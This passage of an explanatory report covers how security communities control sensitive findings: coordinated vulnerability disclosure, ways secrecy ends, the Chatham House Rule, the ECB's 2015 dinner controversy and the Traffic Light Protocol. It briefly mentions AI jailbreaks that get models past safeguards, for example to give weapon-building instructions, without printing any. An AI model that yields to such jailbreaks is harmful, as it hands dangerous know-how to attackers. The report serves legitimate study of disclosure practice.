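# How security communities govern the sharing of sensitive findings at conferences

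## What a sharing rule controls, and how it can fail

A sensitive finding is a research result that could help someone cause serious harm as well as prevent it. Examples include a flaw in a bank's login page and the discovery of what lets a flu strain spread more easily. Researchers in computer security, biology and nuclear security have worked out rules for sharing such findings with people who can put them to good use while keeping them from people who would do damage. Academic writers often call the danger an information hazard, which the philosopher Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as the risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it.

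Most of the vocabulary comes from computer security. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. The definition in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability* includes careless settings and design decisions as well as programming mistakes. (CERT/CC is the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has helped people report flaws since 1988.) An exploit is working code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability, and a person can know of a vulnerability for months without having an exploit for it. The closest equivalent in AI is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. In one example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a jailbreak can get a model to give instructions for building weapons.

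Coordinated disclosure means first telling the people who can fix a flaw, then publishing once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. Many people call this "responsible" disclosure. CERT/CC advises against the word because vendors use it to accuse researchers of publishing before there is a patch, and researchers use it to accuse vendors of taking too long to write one. *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* reduces the process to two questions, "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?", which people keep asking until the answers are "nothing" and "no one".

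### Why people share dangerous results, and why they meet to do it

Telling nobody about a result keeps it from defenders as well as attackers. Installing a patch takes work, and CERT/CC observes that organisations often put it off until they have a reason to do it. That reason is often the news that a vulnerability exists. When a maker repairs a flaw without mentioning it, far fewer customers install the repair.

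Findings also need checking, because a researcher may have misjudged how serious a flaw is, or the maker's patch may not fix it. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with partners at home and in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, advises makers to show the fix to the researcher who reported the problem. Researchers also win jobs and grants with work that other people can see, which is one reason CERT/CC credits whoever reported a flaw unless that person asks it not to.

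Much of this could happen by email, but a meeting also lets people question the person who did the work and get to know each other before they have to trust one another with something worse. It also creates a deadline. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Timing* describes a rise in vulnerability reports a few months before the big conferences. Speakers who plan to show a new method of attack tend to find flaws in real products while they prepare, and they have to tell the makers before they present. A maker who might otherwise have put off a decision has to make one by August, however hard the flaw is to fix.

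August matters because two conferences, DEF CON and Black Hat USA, take place in Las Vegas in the same week. According to Colston's *DEF CON* (2026), DEF CON began in 1993 with 30 people in a hot tub. EFF (2026), the digital-rights group, describes it as the world's largest annual hacker convention. Black Hat USA draws more corporate security staff. What speakers say also reaches people far from Las Vegas. Whittaker (2026) compiled *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def Con, and BSides Las Vegas* from live streams, press reports and tips, without attending.

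Incident responders, who deal with break-ins as they happen, also hold smaller meetings for members and invited guests to compare notes on attacks that their employers would rather not discuss in public. Biosecurity meetings bring biologists together with health officials and security specialists. Their best-known forerunner is the Asilomar conference, which followed scientists' 1974 call to pause certain DNA experiments. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that the main security worry in biology is shifting from materials to information. At nuclear security meetings, plant operators, regulators and researchers, many of whom work under secrecy laws, discuss how to protect material and sites.

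### Five things a rule can limit

A speaker who asks an audience to "keep this confidential" hasn't told it much. CERT/CC notes that audience, timing and the amount of information can all vary from one disclosure to another. At a meeting there are also the questions of whom to name and whom to let in. That makes five separate limits:

- Who is named. Listeners may repeat the substance but not say who gave the talk, or who came.
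- Who may be told. Listeners may pass the information to, say, their own colleagues and nobody else.
- When. Nobody may publish before an agreed date, which is what an embargo means.
- Who is in the room. The organisers admit only people they have invited or vetted.
- Which details the speaker gives. CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes the usual practice in software: even the agreed public announcement leaves out the proof of concept, a demonstration that the attack works, so that attackers need longer to build their own.

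An invented case shows how much these differ. A researcher finds a flaw in the electronic lock that many pharmacies fit to their medicine cabinets. The lock's maker needs until 1 October to produce a fix. In July the researcher describes the problem at a workshop, with all five limits in force: nobody may name the speaker, listeners may tell only colleagues at their own organisation, nobody may publish before 1 October, a steward checks each arrival against a list, and everyone agrees to leave the steps for opening the lock out of slides and articles.

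One listener emails a friend at another company about the flaw without naming the researcher. This respects the limit on naming, so the researcher is safe from an angry manufacturer, but the pharmacies are worse off. The steward did nothing wrong, since the listener was on the list. A second listener tells only her own colleagues, as the rule allows, but accidentally reveals who gave the talk. The researcher may lose a contract as a result, though the pharmacies are no worse off.

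The limits on timing and detail can also fail separately. If a trade newsletter reports in August that these locks have a serious flaw but prints no steps for exploiting it, it breaks the agreed date but not the limit on detail. The reverse happens if everyone waits until 1 October and the researcher then posts full instructions while half the pharmacies have yet to install the fix. The door check can also fail without harming anyone, as when an uninvited salesman gets past the steward, sits through the talk and never mentions it to anyone.

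Asking whether a sharing rule worked is therefore too vague, because its limits protect different people. A limit on naming protects the speaker but not the pharmacies, even if everyone follows it. The limit on who may be told probably matters most for the pharmacies, because the same facts carry different risks with different audiences. Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, discussing biological research, point out that telling one key researcher can sometimes bring almost all the benefit of sharing an idea while avoiding most of the risk.

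### Five ways secrecy ends

A leak occurs when information reaches people the sharing rule was meant to exclude, or reaches them before the agreed date. Secrecy can end because someone breaks the rule, deliberately or by accident, because an outsider works out the secret from clues or discovers it independently, or because a court or government forces disclosure. These causes call for different remedies, and little can be done about some of them.

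CERT/CC's *Intentional or Accidental Leaks* treats malicious leaks as rare and misunderstandings as more common. Someone who leaks deliberately may do it for money or because they believe the public ought to know. The document advises against punishing suspected leakers, though anyone remains free to stop working with them. That leaves reputation as the main deterrent, and it works best among people who expect to deal with one another again.

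Secrets can leak by accident, as when someone copies the wrong person into an email or talks too much at a conference. CISA and its partners warn that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak, even unintentionally. If each of *n* people independently has a chance *p* of letting the secret out, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance each, ten people give a risk of about 10%, and a hundred people a risk of about 63%. The 1% is made up, and real people's slips are not independent, but a large group can still pose a substantial risk even if each member is careful.

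Outsiders can infer a sensitive finding from clues even when no one has broken a promise. For example, someone might read the title of a talk in a conference programme, then notice that a manufacturer has started urging its customers to update. CERT/CC's *Independent Discovery* warns that even a casual remark about having found interesting things in a product can lead someone else to look there.

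The most useful clue may be that a flaw exists. Searching for flaws takes time and may turn up nothing, but someone who knows that a particular feature of a product contains a serious vulnerability knows that it is worth looking and where to look. CERT/CC has seen this be enough for a skilled person to find the flaw, and it advises researchers, "Don't tease." The forum post *Types of information hazards* lists two of Bostrom's categories that apply here: an idea hazard, where a general idea creates risk even without a detailed specification, and an attention hazard, where drawing attention to something causes harm, even if it is already known.

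This is awkward, because people also install patches when they learn that a flaw exists. Announcing a flaw before anyone can act on it can give attackers the advantage until a fix arrives, as CERT/CC acknowledges. Once there is a fix, the same announcement mostly helps defenders. An early announcement can still be useful, because customers can sometimes protect themselves without a patch. In 2004, CERT/CC responded to a flaw in the most popular web browser of the day by advising people to use a different one. But a speaker who announces a flaw early may have protected much less than it seems, even by withholding every technical detail.

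Rediscovery is when someone else independently finds the same flaw while it is still secret. Estimates of how often it happens vary widely. Among the studies that CERT/CC collects, Finifter and colleagues found that more than one party had independently discovered 15 of 668 vulnerabilities in Chrome (2.25%). Herr and Schneier put the rate at 11% to 20% a year for browsers in 2013–2015, and at 22% for Android phones in 2015–2016. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) calls research on the question sparse and reports that the probability differs significantly between types of vulnerability. These figures predate AI systems that can search code for flaws at scale, so today's rates may well be higher.

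Taken at face value, a rediscovery rate of 20% a year implies about a 5% chance of rediscovery during a ninety-day embargo, if the risk is even through the year. The embargo cannot lower that chance, because it does not bind someone who finds the flaw independently. The only defence is to finish the fix sooner, which is why CISA and its partners say that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk.

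Rediscovery is also easy to mistake for a leak. When the developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption program, received a second report of the flaw later known as Heartbleed, they suspected a leak. Conversely, a second report may look like an independent discovery when the finders had shared information. Researchers swap notes, and CERT/CC has seen people share a flaw with friends before reporting it so that several of them could claim part of the reward.

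A court or government can also compel disclosure. A judge may order a researcher to hand over notes, or a law may require a company to report a flaw to a state agency. A private promise of confidentiality will not normally override either. Unlike in the other four cases, the secret goes to a known recipient, who may keep it confidential, though the speaker might not have trusted them with it.

### Why kept secrets are hard to count

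Famous leaks are good evidence of how a sharing rule can fail but very weak evidence of how often it does, because the press rarely covers rules that hold. An embargo that holds ends in a routine notice to customers, and a closed session that stays closed gives journalists nothing to write about. Suppose that speakers share a thousand findings in confidence and fifty of them leak, a failure rate of 5%. If the press covers ten of the leaks and none of the other 950 findings, somebody who follows the press will know of ten cases, all of them failures.

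Failures are also undercounted. An attacker who learns a secret from loose talk has every reason to keep quiet about it, so some rules appear to have held when they did not. It is hard to say how large this undercount is.

Better estimates start from a complete set of secrets and track what happened to each one. Researchers can rarely do this, because people who hold such sets tend not to share them. Ablon and Bogart studied one, a stockpile of zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws unknown to the software's makers. They estimated, in a figure quoted by CERT/CC, that other people had discovered and disclosed about 5.7% of the flaws after a year. The remaining flaws, roughly 94%, would not appear on any list of famous leaks. The estimate excludes cases where someone found a flaw and told nobody. The stockpile's holders also had stronger reasons to keep their secrets than a conference audience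 of several hundred has.

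## How the Chatham House Rule protects speakers

The Chatham House Rule is the best-known rule for confidential meetings. Under its current text, "participants are free to use the information received", provided that they reveal "neither the identity nor the affiliation" of a speaker or any other participant. The rule comes from Chatham House, a London think tank formally called the Royal Institute of International Affairs, but unconnected groups also use it, including some nuclear security workshops.

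Under the Chatham House Rule, a listener may act on what she heard, repeat it to a friend or print it in a newspaper. She may not name the speaker or give the speaker's affiliation, because a description like "an engineer at the lock's manufacturer" can identify one person almost as well as a name does. The ban also covers members of the audience, whose attendance can itself be a clue. If a carmaker sends two lawyers to a workshop on flaws in braking software, a competitor may guess why. A chair can apply the Rule to one hour of a meeting and leave the rest on the record.

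In practice the Rule is a little looser than its wording. Organisers sometimes have to name speakers to publicise a meeting. The Institute accepts this in its guidance and asks people to follow the spirit of the Rule: nobody should afterwards do anything to identify, openly or by implication, who said what. Wadds' *Chatham House Rule explained* (2017) adds that participants may identify themselves as the source of their own comments.

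### The clause that the Institute dropped

The Institute adopted the Rule in 1927 and revised it in 1992 and 2002. An older version also forbade listeners to mention that they had heard the information at an Institute meeting. In the forum post *Chatham House Rule*, Vegter (2003) quotes this clause as part of the 1927 original and dates its removal to 1992.

That date is too early. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 November 2000 vol 356 c692W* (2000) records that the British foreign secretary, Robin Cook, included the clause when he described the Rule to Parliament in November 2000. The clause also appears in a March 2001 printout of Chatham House's own web page, which a New Zealand council attached to a report. The printout mentions the 1992 revision, so the clause evidently survived it. Vegter's post of June 2003 gives the current text, without the clause. The Institute must have dropped it between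 March 2001 and June 2003, almost certainly in the 2002 revision, which Citizendium's *Chatham House Rule* also lists. What changed in 1992 is unclear. Chatham House's *Our history* confusingly prints today's wording beside the year 1927.

The change can make speakers easier to identify. Under the old text, someone who read an unattributed claim could not tell which meeting it came from. Now a listener may write that she heard it at a particular workshop in May, which narrows the possible speakers to the people who were there. Some organisations still use the stricter version. *The Chatham House Rule*, from the Estonian defence think tank ICDS, forbids participants to disclose that they received the information at the meeting. Two organisers who announce "the Chatham House Rule" may therefore mean different versions, and speakers may not know which applies unless the organisers circulate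 the text.

### What people confuse it with

A minister, Douglas Hogg, once told Parliament that a meeting on arms control had taken place under "Chatham house rules" and was "thus off the record", according to Hansard's *HC Deb 12 December 1990 vol 182 cc422-3W* (1990). This is a common mistake. Chatham House's *Code of conduct* defines "off the record" as meaning that nobody may publish the information, and the Institute keeps that option for meetings where it considers the Rule too weak. "Not for attribution" is a journalist's term and usually allows a vague description of the source. Usage varies, but the main differences are these:

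| Terms of the meeting | May listeners publish the content? | May they identify the speaker? |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | Yes | Yes, by name |
| Not for attribution | Yes | Only by an agreed description, such as "a regulator" |
| Chatham House Rule | Yes | No, and they may not identify anyone else who came |
| Off the record | No | No |
| Full confidentiality | No, and they may not repeat it privately | No |

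Skytalks, a series of unrecorded hacker talks in Las Vegas, has also used the Rule's name. The confusion is dangerous for a speaker with a sensitive finding. If she understands the Rule as Hogg does, she may describe a method believing it will stay in the room, while a listener who has read the Rule knows he may publish it.

### Where anonymity runs out

Suppose forty people attend a workshop on hospital security and only one of them designs infusion pumps. She mentions a weakness in how the pumps receive updates. Even if a listener repeats this without naming her, anyone who knows who attended can identify her. To protect her, the listener has to either keep quiet or make the point so general that it could have come from anybody. Either way, he is no longer free to use the information. Organisers can reduce this problem by inviting several people from each trade.

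A published list of participants makes speakers easier to identify, and invoking the Rule cannot make a public list private again. If the programme gives each speaker's name and talk title, there is little left to hide. Organisers therefore have to start taking precautions before the meeting. RFF's *Chatham House Rule* describes how the American research institute Resources for the Future runs such events, including how it limits the circulation of speaker lists and agendas. The institute's staff also leave names and affiliations out of their notes.

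A speaker may later repeat in public what she said at a private workshop. Anyone may then quote the public statement, but other participants still may not reveal that she said the same thing at the workshop. This restriction can matter a good deal if a dispute arises over who knew about a flaw and when. The speaker may disclose her own earlier remarks, but she should avoid identifying other participants. For example, if she writes that she argued with a pump's manufacturer at the workshop, she reveals that the manufacturer was there.

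The Rule does not stop listeners from sharing or using a dangerous method. If a researcher reads out a working jailbreak to a room of fifty people, one of them can post the full text on a public website that evening without breaking the Rule, as long as he identifies nobody. A listener who goes home and tries the jailbreak hasn't broken it either. A speaker who wants to prevent this needs a separate agreement about who may be told, or has to leave out the details that make the jailbreak work.

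Non-disclosure agreements can apply alongside the Rule, because permission under the Rule does not cancel a duty that someone already has. Hansard's *HC Deb 15 July 1998 vol 316 c205W* (1998) records an MP asking what civil servants could divulge under the Rule. The minister David Clark replied that they had no specific guidance and that their ordinary duty not to disclose confidential official information applied. A non-disclosure agreement would bind its signatories in the same way, but a student at the same session who had not signed one would be free to publish.

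The Rule is much better suited to candour about failures. According to the Institute's 2001 page, it is meant to let people speak as individuals and express views their organisations may not share. An employee of an AI company might admit that a safeguard had failed, or a researcher might complain that a manufacturer had threatened to sue. AI safety researchers have adopted the Rule for some of their meetings. Commenters on the forum post *On the Chatham House Rule* mention a workshop run by the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with risks from advanced technology, and the annual workshops of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

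### A central banker's dinner in London

A meeting held under the Rule on 18 May 2015 caused a public row, although nobody seems to have broken the Rule. At the time, the European Central Bank (ECB) was buying €60 billion of bonds and other assets a month to stimulate the economy. Benoît Cœuré, the ECB executive board member responsible for market operations, spoke that evening at a private dinner in a Knightsbridge hotel. The guests included hedge fund managers and bankers, according to The Irish Times' *O'Reilly challenges ECB for disclosing bond plans over dinner*. The dinner followed an academic conference, and one of the organisers was a research centre funded by the hedge fund Brevan Howard.

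Cœuré's speech *How binding is the zero lower bound?* (2015) dealt mostly with negative interest rates, but he also told the guests that the ECB was "moderately frontloading" its purchases. It would buy somewhat more in May and June so that it could buy less during the summer holidays, when there is less trading.

The public learned of Cœuré's remarks the next morning. The euro fell by more than 1.5%, according to ForexLive's *Traders pissed off as Coeure ECB speech delivered in private* (2015), and Central Banking's *Euro tumbles as ECB accelerates asset purchases* reported that it dropped below $1.12. An ECB spokesman said the Bank would not normally publish a speech given under the Chatham House Rule. He said it had meant to publish this one as Cœuré delivered it, but an "internal procedural error" had delayed it. The Irish Times put the delay at more than 12 hours.

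On 27 May 2015 Emily O'Reilly, the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, asked the ECB's president for a detailed account of how potentially market-sensitive information had reached a limited audience. She made the request in a letter, *speech delivered by a member of the ECB Executive Board* (2015), and told reporters she had no reason to believe anything sinister had happened.

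In its reply of 10 June, the ECB (2015) argued that the change was already visible in its weekly figures. On both 11 and 18 May it had reported purchases of €13.7 billion, up from €9.2 billion to €11.7 billion in each of the five previous weeks. This argument is only partly convincing, because traders could not learn from two high weeks that the Bank intended to keep buying faster through June, or why, and Cœuré's guests heard both. The fall in the euro after publication suggests that the speech contained news, although currencies move for many reasons. The letters do not show whether any guest traded on the information.

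The harm came from unequal access, which the Rule does not prevent. Any guest could have told a news agency that night what was said without breaking the Rule. Even then, outsiders would have received an anonymous rumour, while the guests knew that it came from the man in charge of market operations. In a case like this, hiding the speaker's identity makes the information much less useful, but only to people who were not there.

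The ECB's remedy therefore dealt with who receives information and when, and had little to do with naming speakers. In October the ECB (2015) published principles meant to keep market-sensitive information from reaching select groups. In December the European Ombudsman (2015) welcomed these, along with plans to publish board members' meetings and a wider ban on discussing monetary policy in the week before a decision. The current version, *Guiding principles for external communication for high-level officials*, allows an official to make potentially market-sensitive remarks at an event only if the institution publishes them, in principle as the speech starts, or the public can follow live, or reporters present can pass the news on immediately.

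A security workshop can give attendees the same kind of advantage, because those who hear about a serious flaw can protect their own systems weeks before anyone else knows about it. This may be sensible if they run hospitals, but the organisers should decide who gets this advantage when they draw up the guest list, since the Rule does not cover who is invited.

### What happens to someone who breaks it

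Chatham House's own meetings are normally on the record, and it states that only a small proportion use the Rule. Its code asks organisers to make clear from the outset whether the Rule applies, to record the agreement in writing, and to read the text aloud or send it to everyone in advance.

Telling participants beforehand that the Rule applies guards against disputes like the one in Tax Research's *For the record meetings blogging and the Chatham House rule* (2012). A blogger spoke at a think tank's meeting, wrote about it, and was accused of breaking the Rule. According to the blogger, neither the chair nor the advance notes had mentioned the Rule. One speaker had asked not to be quoted on one issue, and the blogger had agreed.

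If someone complains about a breach at one of the Institute's own events, at least two senior managers review the complaint, normally within two weeks. They may settle it with a written apology or send a warning letter. In serious cases the chief executive can end a membership immediately or bar a non-member from coming back. An expelled member has 21 working days to appeal to the chair of the Institute's council, who may ask up to two other council members to help hear the appeal.

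The Institute takes no responsibility for breaches at other organisations' events. As Wadds notes, the organisers of those events set the penalty, and most likely they will stop inviting the offender. Some organisations have no penalty, and according to the Institute's 2001 page, the Rule then depends on people seeing it as "morally binding". Exclusion, like the loss of a good reputation, mainly deters people who expect to come back, and organisers can't impose it without finding out who broke the Rule.

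### The case against the Rule

*The Chatham House Rule Should be the Exception* (Dutton, 2018) argues that organisers apply the Rule out of habit and should keep it for exceptional cases. Critics of the Bilderberg meetings, which bring together 120 to 150 politicians, executives and other prominent people every year under the Rule, complain that policymakers can reach decisions there without answering to the public. Readers of an anonymous argument against regulation also cannot tell whether it came from an academic or from the company that the regulation would affect.

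Another complaint is that nobody can check what an anonymous speaker said. The blogger Seymour encountered this problem at a conference on freedom of information and political spin. The former diplomat Sir Jeremy Greenstock had asked for the Rule in advance because he was concerned about how people would interpret his comments. Another speaker, the politician Tony Benn, called the Rule "utterly disgraceful" and said he would ignore it. Seymour argued that a story without a source is not credible, since the writer could be making it up. One reader replied that people speak more freely when nobody will attribute their words to them, but conceded that they also lie more freely.

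Supporters answer that speakers would often stay silent without the Rule. Another of Seymour's readers, who had evidently organised such events, wrote that some key people would otherwise not turn up or would say nothing of interest. RFF reports that participants find the Rule useful for learning where other organisations stand. These accounts are plausible, but they come from people who chose to use the Rule, and they do not show how much the same speakers would have said on the record.

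Some critics would rather loosen the Rule than drop it. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant, in *On the Chatham House Rule*, proposes keeping attendance secret only when people opt in. A commenter suggests giving participants time at the end to waive their anonymity. Waivers can expose speakers who want to stay anonymous, as happened at Seymour's conference. Several speakers said they did not mind being quoted, which left Greenstock conspicuous, and Seymour then published that Greenstock had asked for the Rule. If four of five speakers on a panel waive their anonymity, any unattributed remark from the panel must be the fifth speaker's.

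The complaint that unattributed claims are hard to check applies less to technical findings than to politics. A claim about what a ministry intends is worth little if readers don't know who made it, but an engineer can test a claimed flaw in a lock without that information. She does need enough detail to repeat the test, and the Rule lets her publish that detail.

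## How the Traffic Light Protocol limits who may be told

The Chatham House Rule lets a listener repeat what she heard to anyone, whereas the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) limits who may be told. Its labels, from RED to CLEAR, show recipients how far they may pass information on. People who respond to computer break-ins put the labels on emails, reports and slides, and announce them at meetings. The current text, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, comes from their international association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST). TLP has no label for hiding who spoke, so organisers can apply the Chatham House Rule as well.

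### From NISCC to FIRST

The labels began at Britain's National Infrastructure Security Co-ordination Centre (NISCC). SCL's *NISCC and the Internet Security Threat* describes the centre's main job as protecting the country's critical infrastructure from electronic attack. Help Net Security's *FIRST launches Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 with important updates* dates the protocol to 1999. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) says it had been in use for "nearly two decades", which suggests it started a few years after 1999.

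Thomas Millar, a US government adviser who co-chaired FIRST's TLP group, explained the protocol's purpose in APNIC's *Enhancing Traffic Light Protocol with IEP* (2018). Small groups of teams from different organisations wanted to exchange warnings without negotiating terms each time, and they needed to trust that only the right people would see them. Government secrecy markings were little help because they limit information to people with a security clearance.

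*ISTLP* (Stikvoort, 2009) adapted NISCC's rules for use by the incident response teams that Trusted Introducer accredits. Teams could keep their own labelling systems but had to recognise the four colours RED, AMBER, GREEN and WHITE.

Organisations still defined the colours differently. According to a timeline from US-CERT (2017), US-CERT, the US government's incident response team, adopted TLP throughout in September 2011. In September 2014 it widened AMBER to cover outside "parties who need to know", then returned to the narrower wording about a month later. A sender and a recipient could both follow AMBER and still disagree about who was allowed to see a document.

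In 2015, FIRST set up a group that wrote common definitions, and version 1.0 of FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* came out on 31 August 2016. Version 2.0 followed in August 2022 and, according to FIRST, replaced the old text on 1 January 2023. It renamed WHITE as CLEAR, added AMBER+STRICT, and defined "community", "organization" and "clients". Version 2.0 is still current, according to INCIBE's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, a page from Spain's national cybersecurity institute.

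### One warning under five labels

Suppose attackers get into a hospital's network through an account that a supplier uses for remote maintenance. The hospital's security chief describes the attack to a meeting of twelve people. One of them, Omar, works for a company that monitors the networks of forty other hospitals. The label determines whom he may tell:

| Label | FIRST's limit | Whom Omar may tell |
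|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only | Nobody outside the meeting, not even his manager |
| AMBER+STRICT | The recipient's organisation, where people need to know | Colleagues who need the warning to protect the company or its clients |
| AMBER | The recipient's organisation and its clients, where they need to know | Those colleagues, and any of the forty hospitals that need the warning |
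| GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through publicly accessible channels | Also responders at rival companies and at other hospitals |
| CLEAR | No limit, apart from copyright | Anyone, including a newspaper |

FIRST intends RED for information that nobody can act on without significant risk to the privacy, reputation or operations of those involved. AMBER, with or without STRICT, is for information that recipients need help to act on but that would be risky to share more widely. GREEN is for raising awareness among peers, and CLEAR is for information with little or no foreseeable risk of misuse.

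In the Traffic Light Protocol, "clients" means only the people or organisations that receive cybersecurity services from the recipient's organisation. This includes Omar's forty hospitals but not their patients.

An "organization" is a group with formal membership and common policies. FIRST allows this to be as broad as all the members of an information-sharing body. CISA is stricter and requires the managers of such a body to ask the source before passing an AMBER+STRICT warning to members. Anyone who sends a warning to such a body should therefore say whether its members may receive it.

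A "community" is a group with shared goals, practices and informal trust, and it can include every cybersecurity practitioner in a country. If the source does not define the community, recipients should assume it means people in cybersecurity and defence. A biologist who labels a talk GREEN therefore needs to name her intended community, because most people in the default one work in another field.

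CISA says that people who received the same information may discuss it with one another, whatever its label. They may also use an AMBER+STRICT warning to protect outsiders without showing it to them. For example, Omar's colleagues could look for suspicious maintenance accounts at all forty hospitals, but they could not tell the hospitals about the attack that prompted the search.

### What the labels leave out

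The source chooses the label, and a recipient who wants to share more widely needs the source's explicit permission. The source can also add conditions. In one of CISA's examples, the source lets a recipient inform its parent company, provided that the parent doesn't tell its other subsidiaries.

The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) describes TLP as "not legally binding". Breaking it is not in itself an offence, and it is not a classification scheme like those governments use for state secrets. US agencies follow the labels on cybersecurity information that people share voluntarily, unless this conflicts with law or policy. Coker (2024), in *Doubling Down on Trusted Partnerships*, explained that the government had needed to be clearer about how it handles such information. The labels do not override freedom-of-information laws, so a public body may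 have to release an AMBER report if someone requests it.

Organisations can give the labels more force by writing them into their rules. WaTech's *Traffic Light Protocol Standard* (2024) does this for Washington State's agencies. FS-ISAC, the financial industry's sharing group, includes TLP in its operating rules but defines the labels itself. Its *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* lets members share AMBER information with their own staff and with service providers whose contracts require them to keep it confidential. The AMBER definition does not mention clients, and the least restrictive label is still WHITE.

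A TLP label also includes no instructions for encryption or storage and no end date for the restriction, so a source who wants to delay publication needs a separate embargo. Millar concedes that TLP covers only whom a recipient may tell, and not in much detail. FIRST has a companion system, the Information Exchange Policy, for conditions such as "remove the victim's personal data first" or "keep the source anonymous". Millar expected early adopters to find few other teams ready to use it.

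### Using the labels in a meeting

A speaker can label a whole talk, one slide or a few sentences. Millar describes phone calls in which people discuss one topic as WHITE and then make sure everyone understands that the next is RED. CISA tells listeners to treat speech without a label as CLEAR, unless the conference programme sets another default. Under this rule, a speaker who forgets to announce RED has given everyone permission to publish. Organisers of a meeting on sensitive findings can avoid this by printing a stricter default in the programme.

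FIRST's threat intelligence group labels many of its online talks individually. FIRST's *Webinars and Online Training* lists a 2025 talk on how criminals disguise the source of their internet traffic as AMBER, and only members can watch the recording. The titles and summaries of AMBER talks appear on the same page as those of CLEAR ones. Showing them there is probably harmless for a survey of criminal markets, but riskier for a talk about an unrepaired flaw.

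Labels can also clash with a meeting's own rules. In *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) 2.0*, Desiderá (2022) presented the new version to members of M3AAWG, an industry group that works against spam and other online abuse. The slides carried the label CLEAR, which lets anyone share them, above a footer reading "Confidential to M3AAWG Members". The footer was presumably part of the group's template, and Desiderá's employer, the Brazilian response team CERT.br, has put the slides on its public website. With a more sensitive talk, listeners would have had to ask which instruction applied.

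FIRST does not ban taking notes on RED information, but a listener who saves them in a folder that colleagues can open has shared that information. Version 1.0 of the protocol advised people to exchange RED information verbally or in person in most circumstances, but version 2.0 omits this advice. Desiderá also warns that RED information is for individuals and cannot be used to protect an organisation. RED therefore suits a company's account of its own mistakes better than a report of a flaw that every listener's employer has to fix.

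The 2009 Trusted Introducer rules allowed only people who had signed up to them to take part when RED information was shared. Guests had to leave first, including visiting speakers who were not full members. The same precaution would deal with a journalist in the room. CISA's guidance on AMBER assumes that the source and the recipient have agreed to protect the information, but a journalist who bought a ticket may not have agreed to anything. Organisers need to get the journalist's agreement before the talk starts or ask her to leave, because otherwise she can publish all of it if the speaker gives no label.

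### How the limits stretch

A warning marked AMBER can spread as widely as one marked GREEN without anyone intending it. Suppose Omar forwards the warning to his forty hospitals, still marked AMBER, and each hospital shows it to two other security firms it employs. If each of those firms then warns fifty other clients, the warning could reach 4,000 more organisations. CISA recommends that Omar change the label to AMBER+STRICT when he forwards the warning, so that the hospitals keep it to themselves unless the source agrees otherwise. This works only if every recipient in his position remembers to do it. In October 2022 Desiderá still listed the problem among the cases for which FIRST's group had to write guidance.

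Relabelling does not help when the first recipient already has thousands of clients. AMBER lets a large security company warn every client that needs to know. If the flaw is in common software, that may be most of them, and an accidental leak is likely even if each client is careful. A source who sees such a company on the guest list can choose AMBER+STRICT, or use AMBER and state a narrower limit.

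The 2009 rules counted contractors and outsourced staff working in an organisation as part of it. In *Traffic Light Protocol for cybersecurity responders gets a revamp*, Ducklin points out that version 2.0 does not settle whether they still count, and expects some companies to interpret it generously. CISA says a company needs the source's permission before it shows AMBER information to an outside service provider, even one that provides cybersecurity services.

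The same reasoning seems to apply to an employee who pastes an AMBER report into an AI assistant that another company runs. Doing so gives the text to an outside provider, so on CISA's reading she needs permission first, and with a RED report she should not do it at all. She could argue that the assistant is a tool, like the hosted email service that delivered the report, and that TLP does not regulate tools. The standard's text does not resolve this. FS-ISAC's members have a better case for using such an assistant if the provider's contract guarantees confidentiality and they use it to reduce a risk to their own organisation. An assistant that runs entirely on the employer's own computers avoids the problem. A source who cares about this would do well to add a sentence about AI tools beside the label.

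Some people apply strict labels to information that doesn't need them. MM-ISAC, a sharing group for the mining industry, complains that vendors mark summaries of public news AMBER+STRICT to make them look more valuable. US-CERT's timeline of TLP's history is marked AMBER, though it is on a public website and contains nothing obviously sensitive. Frequent overlabeling gives recipients less reason to take the labels seriously.

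### Marked reports that reached the press

On 18 August 2016 the FBI warned states about attacks on two election systems. Every page of the alert, *Targeting Activity Against State Board of Election Systems* (FBI, 2016), bears the label "TLP: AMBER", and the text forbids release to the media or the public. Yahoo News reported on the alert eleven days later. Others then posted it online, according to *Concerned about hackers, FBI warns states about election security* (Fowler and Tucker, 2016). Threatpost noted that it was unclear how Yahoo had obtained a copy.

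The alert listed eight internet addresses linked to the attacks, so once it was published, the attackers could see which ones the FBI knew about. The FBI had warned that release could harm its investigation, but no public evidence shows whether it did. By then, states had had eleven days to search their records. Voters also learned of the attacks about ten weeks before a presidential election, which many people would count as a benefit. However, an Illinois official had already discussed that state's breach with reporters in July.

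The FBI defined AMBER loosely, letting recipients share information within their own organisations and with anyone else who had a "direct need to know". This was much like the wording that US-CERT had tried and abandoned in 2014. FIRST published its common definition thirteen days after the alert.

In another case, reporters seem to have misunderstood the label. In June 2017 the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security reported that hackers were targeting companies that run nuclear power stations. The New York Times obtained the report and wrote that it carried an amber warning, "the second-highest rating for the severity of the threat" (quoted in emptywheel's *In Mistaking Surveillance for Sabotage, NYT Fearmongers Nukes Again*, 2017). This was almost certainly a TLP label, since US-CERT, part of the department, had long used TLP for everything. If so, it showed how far recipients could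 share the report, not how dangerous the hackers were. SEJ (2017), an association of environmental journalists, quotes the same passage with "sensitivity" in place of "severity", which is closer to what a TLP label means. By then the trade magazine POWER had repeated the "severity" version.

### Why people comply, and what happens as a group grows

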